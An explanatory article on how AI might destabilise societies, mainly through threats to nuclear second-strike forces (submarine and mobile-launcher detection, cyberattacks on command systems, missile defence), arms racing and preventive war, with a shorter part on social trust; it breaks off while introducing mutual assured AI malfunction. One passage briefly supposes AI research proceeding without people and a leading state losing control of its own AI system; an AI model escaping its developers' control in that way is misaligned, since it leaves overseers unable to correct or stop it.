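# Societal destabilisation from AI: nuclear deterrence, social trust and personal relationships

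## What societal destabilisation means

Societal destabilisation occurs when a society or group of states becomes less able to absorb shocks without breaking down. Researchers in security studies, economics, political science and psychology have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this, and most of their work examines two possibilities. First, AI may alter the major powers' confidence that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and peace between them rests partly on that confidence. Second, chatbots, synthetic media and automated accounts may change how far people rely on strangers, on institutions and on each other.

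The definition concerns a capacity, which a society can keep even while suffering terribly. The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 left more than 18,000 people dead or missing and caused a nuclear accident. But courts, banks and elections kept working, and when the prime minister resigned that August, his party chose a successor in the usual way. Japan absorbed both enormous harm and enormous disruption, meaning the interruption of normal life.

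Social change is also distinct from destabilisation. In the United States, the share of women in the labour force rose from about a third in 1950 to about 60% at the end of the century. This changed households, schooling and wages within two generations, but it did not make the country less able to get through a recession or a disputed election.

Tunisia in 2010 shows the opposite combination, a small event with no buffer to stop it. On 17 December Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Four weeks later President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled the country he had ruled for 23 years. Vendors had quarrelled with officials before. Elsewhere people might have pursued the grievance through a court, a newspaper or an election, but under Ben Ali none of these worked as an outlet, and a local protest became a national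 one. Many Tunisians celebrated the result, so the term "destabilisation" does not imply that the order that breaks down was good or bad.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It sorts harms by size, duration and "systemic depth", which is how far they reach into political, economic and social systems and how hard they are to repair. Destabilisation belongs mainly under vulnerability, because the same shock does more damage to a society that has lost its buffers. Such a society may therefore look healthy until a shock arrives, so a run of quiet years is weak evidence of stability.

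### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterring an opponent means convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech as US Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) based American policy on "assured destruction", a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after a surprise attack. Strategists call the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate a secure second strike. McNamara argued that this ability must be real and that the opponent must believe the country has both the weapons and the will to use them.

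His figures show how large a margin planners wanted. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have killed over a third of its population and destroyed half of its industry. A Soviet attack could therefore have eliminated four-fifths of the alert force and still left enough weapons to do that much damage, provided they got through.

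Two opponents that both hold a secure second strike are in a state of mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. Under this arrangement, each side is safer when the other side's weapons are hard to destroy, because an enemy that is sure it can retaliate has no reason to rush to launch.

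Counterforce works against deterrence. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) defines counterforce attacks as strikes meant to disarm an adversary by destroying its nuclear weapons. The idea can sound humane when the aim is to spare civilians, as McNamara (1962) proposed for US strategy in a nuclear war in his "No Cities" speech, though he soon played the proposal down after a public outcry. But forces that can find and destroy missiles during a war can also threaten to do so before one. A state that could destroy its opponent's retaliatory forces would have what McNamara later called a first-strike capability, and the opponent could no longer deter it. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) conclude from improvements in the technology for finding and hitting arsenals that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent".

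The economist Thomas Schelling worked out why vulnerable weapons are dangerous even when nobody wants a war. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how two rational players could become victims of their expectations of each other. In his familiar illustration, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer the burglar to leave, as an article based on a 2017 talk to the American Physical Society puts it, yet each has reason to fear that the other will shoot out of fear.

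Suppose a leader expects to lose A by striking first, since some enemy weapons will survive to retaliate, B if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if neither side strikes. If the leader puts the probability of an enemy attack at p, the expected loss from waiting is p × B, so striking first looks better once p exceeds A/B. Where weapons are vulnerable, a first strike removes most of the retaliation, so A might be 30 when B is 100, and the leader would strike if the probability of an attack seemed just above 30%. Where both sides have a secure second strike, A is nearly as large as B. If A is 95, the leader would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming. p also rises with each side's guess about how frightened the other is, which is the "multiplier" effect that Schelling set out to model.

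Strategic stability is the usual name for the absence of such pressures. Officials have used the term loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, cites three usages, which run from a lack of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, through the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, to peaceful relations in general. He defends a narrow sense with two parts:

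- A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to.
- Arms-race stability exists when neither side has such a reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that the opponent would gain by going first in some future crisis.

Acton regards the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes. It can raise their alert level within hours, as the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing weapons over months. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had studied a first strike the summer before. It can also build more weapons over years. McNamara applied the same reasoning to missile defence in a *Draft Memorandum* to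 President Johnson, arguing that an American system would force the Soviet Union to add offensive weapons without making the United States safer.

Some strategists reject the concept of crisis stability. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected in 1988 that it assumes countries go to war chiefly because they mistake each other's intentions. Acton grants that politics drives war, but replies that stability matters once relations have broken down for some other reason. Findings about AI and crisis stability therefore bear on how a crisis might end, but are little help in predicting how often crises will occur. Acton also warns against judging stability by weapons alone. Emotion, bad advice and poor communication can also push a leader to fire first, though they are harder to model than silo strength and missile accuracy.

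### Three kinds of trust

Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be relied on. Researchers usually measure it with a single question, asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people. In the General Social Survey, which has included the question since 1972, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from about 46% that year to about a third in 2018. Trust differs far more between countries. In the World Values Survey, more than 60% of Norwegians and Swedes say that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10% of Brazilians and Colombians.

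Interviewers measure trust in institutions by asking how much confidence people have in each of several, such as the courts, parliament, the press and the police. The answers often change with the news and with which party holds office. A fall in confidence may also be justified, as when people learn that a court is corrupt. Separate questions measure trust in people the respondent knows, such as family, neighbours and acquaintances. This kind of trust can be strong where social trust is very weak, as in places where people do business only with relatives.

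The main survey question has known faults. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011 that "most people" means a wider circle in some countries than in others, which makes countries harder to compare. In a 2000 study by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, Harvard students played a game with real money, and their answers to the survey question predicted how trustworthy they were better than how much they trusted others. The figures are therefore more useful for following one country over time than for ranking countries, and even then they may reflect how trustworthy people are as much as how trusting.

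Economists care about social trust because it makes transactions cheaper. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1972 that virtually every commercial transaction contains an element of trust. Without it, the parties must pay for lawyers, guards and inspections, or forgo the deal. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997) compared 29 market economies and found that a ten-percentage-point increase in trust was associated with annual growth about 0.8 percentage points higher. This is a correlation in a small sample, and prosperity may itself make people more trusting.

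Political scientists also study trust, because many public goods depend on people doing their part in the expectation that others will too. Examples include paying taxes, following quarantine rules, and accepting an election loss in the belief that the winners will hold another election. Robert Putnam, who studied Italy's regional governments in *Making Democracy Work* (1993), found that institutions with the same formal design performed much better where people had a long habit of joining associations and cooperating. Bo Rothstein and others argue that causation runs the other way, with honest courts and officials producing social trust. If they are right, damage to institutions would reduce trust between strangers after a delay, and a survey taken soon after the damage would miss the effect.

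### What deterrence and trust share

In both nuclear crises and everyday dealings, people act on what they expect others to do. A shopkeeper who makes 20 on a sale if the customer pays later, and loses 80 if the customer disappears, should give credit only when the chance of payment is above 80%. A leader in a nuclear crisis faces the same kind of threshold. Near such a threshold, a small change in belief can cause a large change in behaviour. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. A state that mobilises out of fear gives its rival reason to be afraid, and people in a town where nobody extends credit have little chance to show that they are reliable. A technology that changes what people can know, or think they know, about one another could therefore matter in both settings even if it destroys nothing.

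This is one reason accounts of structural risk, the risk that arises from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions, discuss the two together. The Federation of American Scientists lists escalation, systemic disruption and loss of trust among the consequences of AI-related failures. It also describes strategic interaction as recursive, since each state acts on its reading of other states, which are interpreting signals through their own systems.

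But the similarity between nuclear deterrence and social trust is limited. Deterrence can hold between governments that distrust each other completely, as it did for most of the Cold War, because it rests on fear and on submarines that exist whatever each side thinks of the other's character. Social trust needs some expectation of decency. It is also an average over millions of people, most of whom will never meet, while a few leaders and their staffs decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A society survives many broken promises every day, but nuclear deterrence may not get a second chance after a single failure, and there has been no nuclear war under deterrence from which to estimate how likely one is. Evidence about one therefore transfers poorly to the other, and a survey showing a fall in trust can't be used to judge whether deterrence is weakening.

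### The setting in 2026

Several restraints on the nuclear powers have weakened this year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), though inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Rose Gottemoeller, its chief American negotiator, said in an ABC News report carried by the radio station WHEE that the treaty's "whole value" was predictability. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no talks under way six months later. The United States and Russia each hold roughly 4,000 warheads, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites projections that China will reach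 about 1,000 by 2030. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear "peers". In May the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which 191 states have joined, became the third in a row to end without a consensus document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that a reference to human control over nuclear weapons had already disappeared from the draft, and that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought but announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Chatbots have come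 into mass use over the same few years. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025, and some people now use chatbots for company as well as for work.

Three broad views of how AI will affect nuclear deterrence recur in the literature. The first is that AI erodes stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a scholarly roundtable, leans towards this view for the short to medium term. The second is that existing safeguards will hold. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who have written on AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI cannot give any state total dominance as long as its rivals keep a secure second strike. The third is that AI can strengthen stability, for instance by helping leaders pick real signals out of the noise in a crisis, a possibility the roundtable also takes seriously. Writers on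 trust are divided in similar ways: some expect AI to make people doubt one another, some expect people to adapt as they did to earlier media, and some think the same tools could help people check claims and settle disputes. These views can be compatible. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects the nuclear outcome to vary from state to state, because the more confident a government is in its second strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

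## Whether AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate

For a state to retaliate, some of its weapons must survive the attack, their crews must receive an order to fire, and enough warheads must get through. Strategists call the destruction of a rival's entire arsenal in one blow a "splendid first strike". The argument that AI could make one possible has five premises:

1. AI helps the attacker find weapons that the defender has hidden.
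2. The attacker can then follow them continuously, so that it still knows where they are when the attack begins.
3. The attacker's weapons arrive before the defender can move or fire its own.
4. They destroy nearly all of their targets.
5. The attacker's leaders are confident enough in all of this to give the order.

The premises must all be true at once, and for every kind of nuclear weapon the defender owns. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia, China and the United States keep missiles in silos and on submarines, and Russia and China also carry them on trucks.

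### Silos, trucks and submarines

A silo is an underground launch tube under a heavy cover. Rivals can photograph silos from space while workers are still digging them, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find or track them. For most of the Cold War, silos were safe because missiles were inaccurate. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their 2017 article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would now have about a 90% chance. An attacker would have needed 25 warheads in 1985 to reach the chance of destroying a silo that one warhead gives now. Firing two of today's warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about two intact on average. Better missile guidance and more accurate measurements of the submarine's position produced this improvement without modern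 AI.

Missiles in silos could still be launched before an attack reaches them. Russia and the United States can launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed, and a land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine could shorten this by firing from nearby on a flatter path, which Pimpale says would cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes. Lieber and Press's argument is strong for silos, because a state that relied on them alone might have to choose between losing most of them and launching within minutes on what could be a false alarm.

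Missiles on trucks are harder to target because the trucks hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move between hiding places. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The International Security brief argues that mobile missiles would be easier to find today, with improved radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing. AI matters most for the data processing. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can process, and that pictures of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train software to recognise them.

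A sighting soon goes out of date, though. Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the attacker would need at least four warheads to cover everywhere the truck could be. After half an hour, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 36. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker. But faster trucks are an effective countermeasure, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in.

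Many of the defender's other options are just as simple. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a *Foreign Affairs* article (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), lists nets over roads, decoy vehicles, fewer radio signals, jamming and false information planted in channels that the attacker monitors. A state can do most of this without matching its rival's AI. However, these measures protect launchers that have left their bases, and in peacetime many have not. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face an easier target than an attack during a crisis, when the defender has dispersed its launchers.

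The first two premises are hardest to defend for submarines. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and temperature, depth and the sea floor distort it. Shipping is also adding noise to the oceans, and engineers are making submarines quieter. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other boat.

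The optimistic case for detecting submarines relies on combining several weak signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement may leave a faint wake that radar satellites can pick up. Software could combine these traces with sonar and intercepted signals. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that fire laser pulses into the water, which he says could reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings, and that following a submarine continuously would take many underwater drones. Most of these drones have limited endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position.

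False contacts would be a serious problem for any such system. A system might examine ten million patches of ocean, ten of which contain a submarine. If it wrongly flags only one empty patch in 100,000, each sweep will produce about 100 false contacts and at most ten real ones. AI could discard many of the false ones by checking whether they persist and move as a submarine would. The defender can respond with decoys that keep moving while playing recordings of a submarine.

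History gives some support to both sides. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Lieber and Press therefore argue that no delivery system is inherently secure. But Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy, drawing on work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, told 80,000 Hours that the American advantage was real but never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, objected that Lieber and Press had offered no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of America's own missile submarines. Tom Stefanick, who has studied how detection and evasion are likely to develop, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The Soviet case shows that a fleet can become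 traceable without its owner adapting in time, but it is weak evidence about quiet submarines with open access to the ocean.

### The chance of destroying everything

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the state instead had a hundred mobile launchers and the attacker had a 97% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 5%. If the state had both forces, the chance of destroying everything would be below 2%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 110 targets, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

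On average, one submarine and three launchers would survive the attack in this example. The attack would destroy nearly all of its targets, but a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

These figures assume that failures are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the attacker relies on one detection method that has a 0.9 chance of revealing all ten submarines and otherwise reveals none. Each submarine still faces a 0.9 chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still one. But the chance that none survives rises from 35% to 90%, and in the other 10% of cases all ten survive. A noisy part shared by every submarine of a class could create this kind of weakness. So could a satellite network that finds both submarines and trucks, as Pimpale proposes. A defender can protect itself by varying its equipment and patrol areas, even if no individual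 submarine becomes harder to find.

Shared failures can also limit the attacker's chances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the defender has completely fooled the software that identifies targets, and that otherwise the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines. The chance of destroying all ten is then about 72%, and even perfect weapons could not raise it above 80%. Attackers can test parts of the system, for example by checking a submarine's predicted track against its return to port. But they can't rehearse the whole attack against a real opponent, so a shared error could remain hidden.

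The attacker's chance of success also falls as the number of launchers rises. With a 97% chance of destroying each one, it would have a 54% chance of destroying all twenty launchers in a small force, more than ten times its chance against a hundred. Britain normally keeps just one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker that could find that boat and destroy the others in port would not face this compounding risk of failure.

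### Cutting the line of command

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. To do this by cyberattack, it would have to get into the command system, stay there undetected, disable every important channel at the right moment, and prevent the surviving forces from acting without orders. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches, radars, command centres and radio links. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States are at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

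AI has most clearly strengthened the first step. Pimpale cites Mythos, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, as a demonstration that AI can find software vulnerabilities. But he thinks hackers are unlikely to disable launch-on-warning systems outright, and expects attacks that confuse operators, delay them or make them less confident in what they see. When Rodriguez interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani in November 2025, before the Mythos results, they considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine a state's ability to retaliate, and also the hardest to assess. The 2026 evidence makes it more plausible that attackers could break in, but such models also help defenders find and repair the same flaws.

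Success on a simulated network is only weak evidence about the later steps. People who test AI models for hacking skill usually build the network themselves from familiar software, make sure some path leads to the target, and reset it after each failure. An attacker facing a nuclear command system may not know what software it runs or whether it has any outside connection. Parts of the system use different software and radio frequencies from each other, and some use no digital technology. The attack would have to work on all the important parts at once, at a time set by the military plan, against operators who are looking for intruders. Most of these differences would remain even if the test were a break-in at a real company.

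The attacker would also have to test its malware on its own simulation of the command system, because the victim might mistake a test on the real system for the start of a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy points out that the simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a secret network. Maintaining access to that network for months would further increase the risk of discovery.

Some states have also arranged to retaliate without a working command system. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack had destroyed the leadership. These arrangements make a cyberattack less likely to prevent retaliation, but they carry their own risks.

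A cyberattack could still contribute to a wider attack by delaying orders. A half-hour delay might keep silo missiles in the ground until warheads arrived, or leave missile-carrying trucks parked at their bases. It would have little effect on a submarine whose commander already has instructions. AI hacking is therefore most dangerous to weapons whose survival depends on a prompt order, and the danger could grow where states modernise by replacing analogue equipment with digital. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI itself as becoming more closely integrated with nuclear command.

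### Stopping what survives

Missile defence would protect an attacker whose first strike failed to destroy all of the other side's missiles. The attacker would need to detect the retaliatory launch, track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit nearly all the warheads, within about half an hour. Israel's Iron Dome is a poor guide to whether this is possible, since it protects small areas from much smaller rockets. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's.

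The value of missile defence depends on which weapons survive a first strike. If interceptors stop 90% of warheads, they would probably stop all three fired from three trucks carrying one each, but about 20 of the 200 fired from a submarine would get through. Missile defence therefore helps most against small arsenals and least against submarines, which are the hardest weapons to find.

AI could help missile defences predict missile paths and distinguish warheads from decoys. The second task is difficult because in space, without air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel together. Software needs good examples to learn the difference, and the other side has a strong incentive to hide them or stage misleading missile tests. The retaliating state could also fire from unexpected directions, attack the defences or use manoeuvrable missiles. It could even avoid missiles altogether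 by using an underwater drone, such as the nuclear-armed Poseidon that Russia is developing, or by smuggling weapons into enemy territory in advance.

Pimpale thinks AI could overcome the problem of cost. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit, much like Brilliant Pebbles, an American concept from the 1980s that planners later abandoned because of its cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building more missiles always wins. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the advantage would reverse. That would take a hundredfold fall in cost, and he forecasts about a tenfold one. This would make missile defence far more competitive than it is now, but the interceptor would still cost as much as the missile, and the retaliating state could restore its advantage with cheap decoys.

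### Whether leaders would take the chance

A leader must also decide how likely success has to be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper on the race to build advanced AI, gives a simple formula for the nuclear case as a comparison. Let p be the probability that a first strike disarms the rival before it can retaliate, and V the value of the prize if it does. D is the cost of nuclear war if the strike fails, and I is the cost of mounting the strike, which the attacker pays either way. The expected result of striking is pV − (1 − p)D − I. If waiting costs nothing, the attacker gains by striking only when the prize is worth more than

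V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

If D = 1000 and I = 10, the prize has to exceed 1,020 at p = 0.5, which is more than the losses from the war. The threshold falls to about 122 at p = 0.9 and about 20 at p = 0.99. With the 35% chance of success against ten independent submarines, it is about 1,900. Better detection could therefore weaken deterrence considerably before it makes success certain. But a leader who sees a 10% chance that the intelligence is entirely wrong cannot put p above 0.9, however good the missiles are.

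The formula leaves out the fear of being struck first, which makes a crisis dangerous. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will strike first and cause a loss of 1,000, waiting carries an expected loss of 100. At p = 0.9, including that loss lowers the threshold from about 122 to about 11. This is Schelling's point about vulnerable weapons: a frightened government could find a first strike attractive at a level of confidence that would deter a calm one.

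It is also harder to assign a value to D than the formula suggests, because the damage depends on how many warheads get through. The dominant view among academics is that even 10% of Russia's or China's arsenal would be so devastating that the exact number hardly matters. American policy, however, has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If a partly successful strike cut D from 1,000 to 100, the threshold at p = 0.5 would be 120, about the same as at p = 0.9 with D at 1,000. The dispute about AI and deterrence is therefore partly a political one about how much damage a government would accept.

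Most optimistic writers think leaders would accept very little risk of retaliation. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a 2023 symposium, describes their view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and Winter-Levy puts this down partly to ethical and political limits that the formula ignores. Pimpale expects those limits to weaken as accuracy improves, because attackers could use much smaller weapons. He estimates that deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands, but this assumes that the strike works, and a failed strike would bring retaliation on the attacker's cities.

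A state could benefit from a strong counterforce capability without using it. If both sides believe that one of them would suffer much less in a nuclear war, that side's threats in a crisis become more credible. Lieber and Press see this as a reason for the United States to improve its forces, though they accept that doing so may provoke arms races.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects AI to make such confidence harder to achieve. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that the limits of reasoning under uncertainty stand in the way of total awareness. Better sensors give the attacker more data, but the defender can use AI to corrupt those data. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, imitation signals and tricks against radar. The defender only has to leave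 the attacker in serious doubt about a few weapons to keep p low.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. Geist's argument is strongest where decoys are cheap and the attacker can't check what it has found. But the defender can't be sure that its deceptions are working, so it may fear for its weapons even while the attacker doubts that it could destroy them. Geist holds that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

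### Present systems and much more capable ones

The two camps disagree less about today's major powers than their titles suggest. Lieber and Press say that states can still deploy arsenals that would survive a disarming strike. They expect the strongest states to be able to do so and weaker nuclear states to struggle. In 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly expected key parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. It said that smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that this should reassure nobody, because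 a state that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

Disagreement about future systems is much wider. Pimpale's argument concerns the mid-2030s and a state with a large lead in AI, and it depends on a steep fall in the cost of satellites, drones and interceptors. He supports it with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production and bought-in parts, where Pimpale does expect savings. A satellite's star tracker, a camera that works out which way the craft is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving would still require lower costs throughout the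 supply chain, including for manual work.

Generous and colleagues worry that nuclear forces change too slowly to keep up with AI. The first of the new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. AI can easily make thousands of attempts at a technical problem if the answers are also easy to check, and Generous and colleagues name the detection of undersea vehicles as one such problem. Checking may be easy for software tested on old sonar recordings, but it is harder against a rival's newest submarine. Their point about delay is sound for submarines but much weaker for trucks, which a state can cover with nets or surround with decoys in far less than a decade.

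Even if an AI system solved the technical problems overnight, the attacker's armed forces would still need time to test new technology, change their plans and train people. Geist argues that some of the problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, meaning that no realistic amount of computing could solve them. Winter-Levy declined to go quite that far when he discussed the idea with 80,000 Hours. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion, because rivals might not adapt fast enough.

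How much warning a rival gets depends on the kind of advance. The rival would see thousands of new satellites years before they were all in place, and would probably notice a sea full of drones or a continental missile defence just as early. Better software for analysing data the attacker already collects might leave no visible trace. It could help most in finding missile-carrying trucks, because images are plentiful, and less in finding submarines, because sensors pick up so little. A government that suspected such an advance would have reason to disperse or enlarge its forces without waiting for proof.

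## Arms racing and the fear of being overtaken

AI could make war more likely even if every nuclear power kept its ability to retaliate, because governments act on their fears. A government may arm itself because it fears what a rival's AI can already do. If it fears what that AI will be able to do in a few years, it may also consider going to war before then.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists speak of a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. Suppose state A buys software to analyse satellite images, hoping for earlier warning of an attack. State B can't tell how good the software is, or whether it can also find missile trucks. B's planners assume that it can, because they would only waste some money if they overestimated it but could lose their arsenal if they underestimated it. They build more launchers and keep more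 of them dispersed and ready to fire. A now sees a larger and more alert force, plans for the worst too, and buys more sensors, which seems to confirm B's fears. This can happen even if neither state wants a war and the software doesn't work.

AI makes the first step worse because it is hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's ships and missiles, but they can count little of its AI beyond the size of its data centres, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Experts dispute what tests of AI models measure, and nobody knows how test scores translate into results in battle. Americans made large errors even about weapons they could count. In the 1950s they believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and neither existed. Satellite photographs helped to settle the matter in 1961, but a photograph of a data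 centre shows its size and little about the models inside.

In earlier arms races, a state could fall behind and still be fairly safe. Germany launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, yet the German navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders wouldn't tolerate such a ratio in AI, because they think whoever is ahead will take everything and the others may never catch up. Some American commentators called the release of DeepSeek's R1, a surprisingly capable Chinese model, a "Sputnik moment". But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by Mazarr for the research organisation RAND, finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having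 the best model. The all-or-nothing view is common, but a crisis in which both governments hold it is not inevitable.

### Why a state might fight before it is overtaken

In a 1995 article on why rational states go to war, the political scientist James Fearon described the commitment problem, in which two states could both gain from a bargain but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself, so each expects 40 from a war. One state will soon be strong enough to win 95% of the time. If bargains reflect what each side could take by force, the other state can then expect only about 5, so it does better by fighting now. Both would prefer a lasting even split to war, but nothing will make the rising state keep to that split once it is stronger.

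The declining state in this example prefers war only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 10 percentage points, a drop equal in value to the damage it would suffer in a war. Nuclear weapons make that damage far greater. If a war would do 200 in damage to each side, fighting now is worth −150, and surrendering the whole 100 would be better. A secure second strike therefore discourages preventive war as well as surprise attack. The exception is a government that expects to lose much more than the 100, perhaps because it thinks its rival will destroy it or rule it permanently.

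*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. The United States and Israel did attack Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Perry World House judges that their efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it give up the programme have not succeeded so far. These cases suggest that governments consider preventive war more often than they start one, and are more willing to start one against a state without nuclear weapons.

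A race for very advanced AI could create an unusually severe commitment problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. If this made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace, and a state that had been slightly behind might soon face weapons it couldn't counter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the technology was for peaceful use. Even if the assurance were sincere, the leading state might lose control of its own system.

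This reasoning depends on a small lead quickly becoming a large one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, rivals would have time to adapt, and no single moment would look like the last chance to act. But governments would have to share his forecast for it to help calm a crisis.

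### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose turning the fear of being overtaken into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state would refrain from seeking AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

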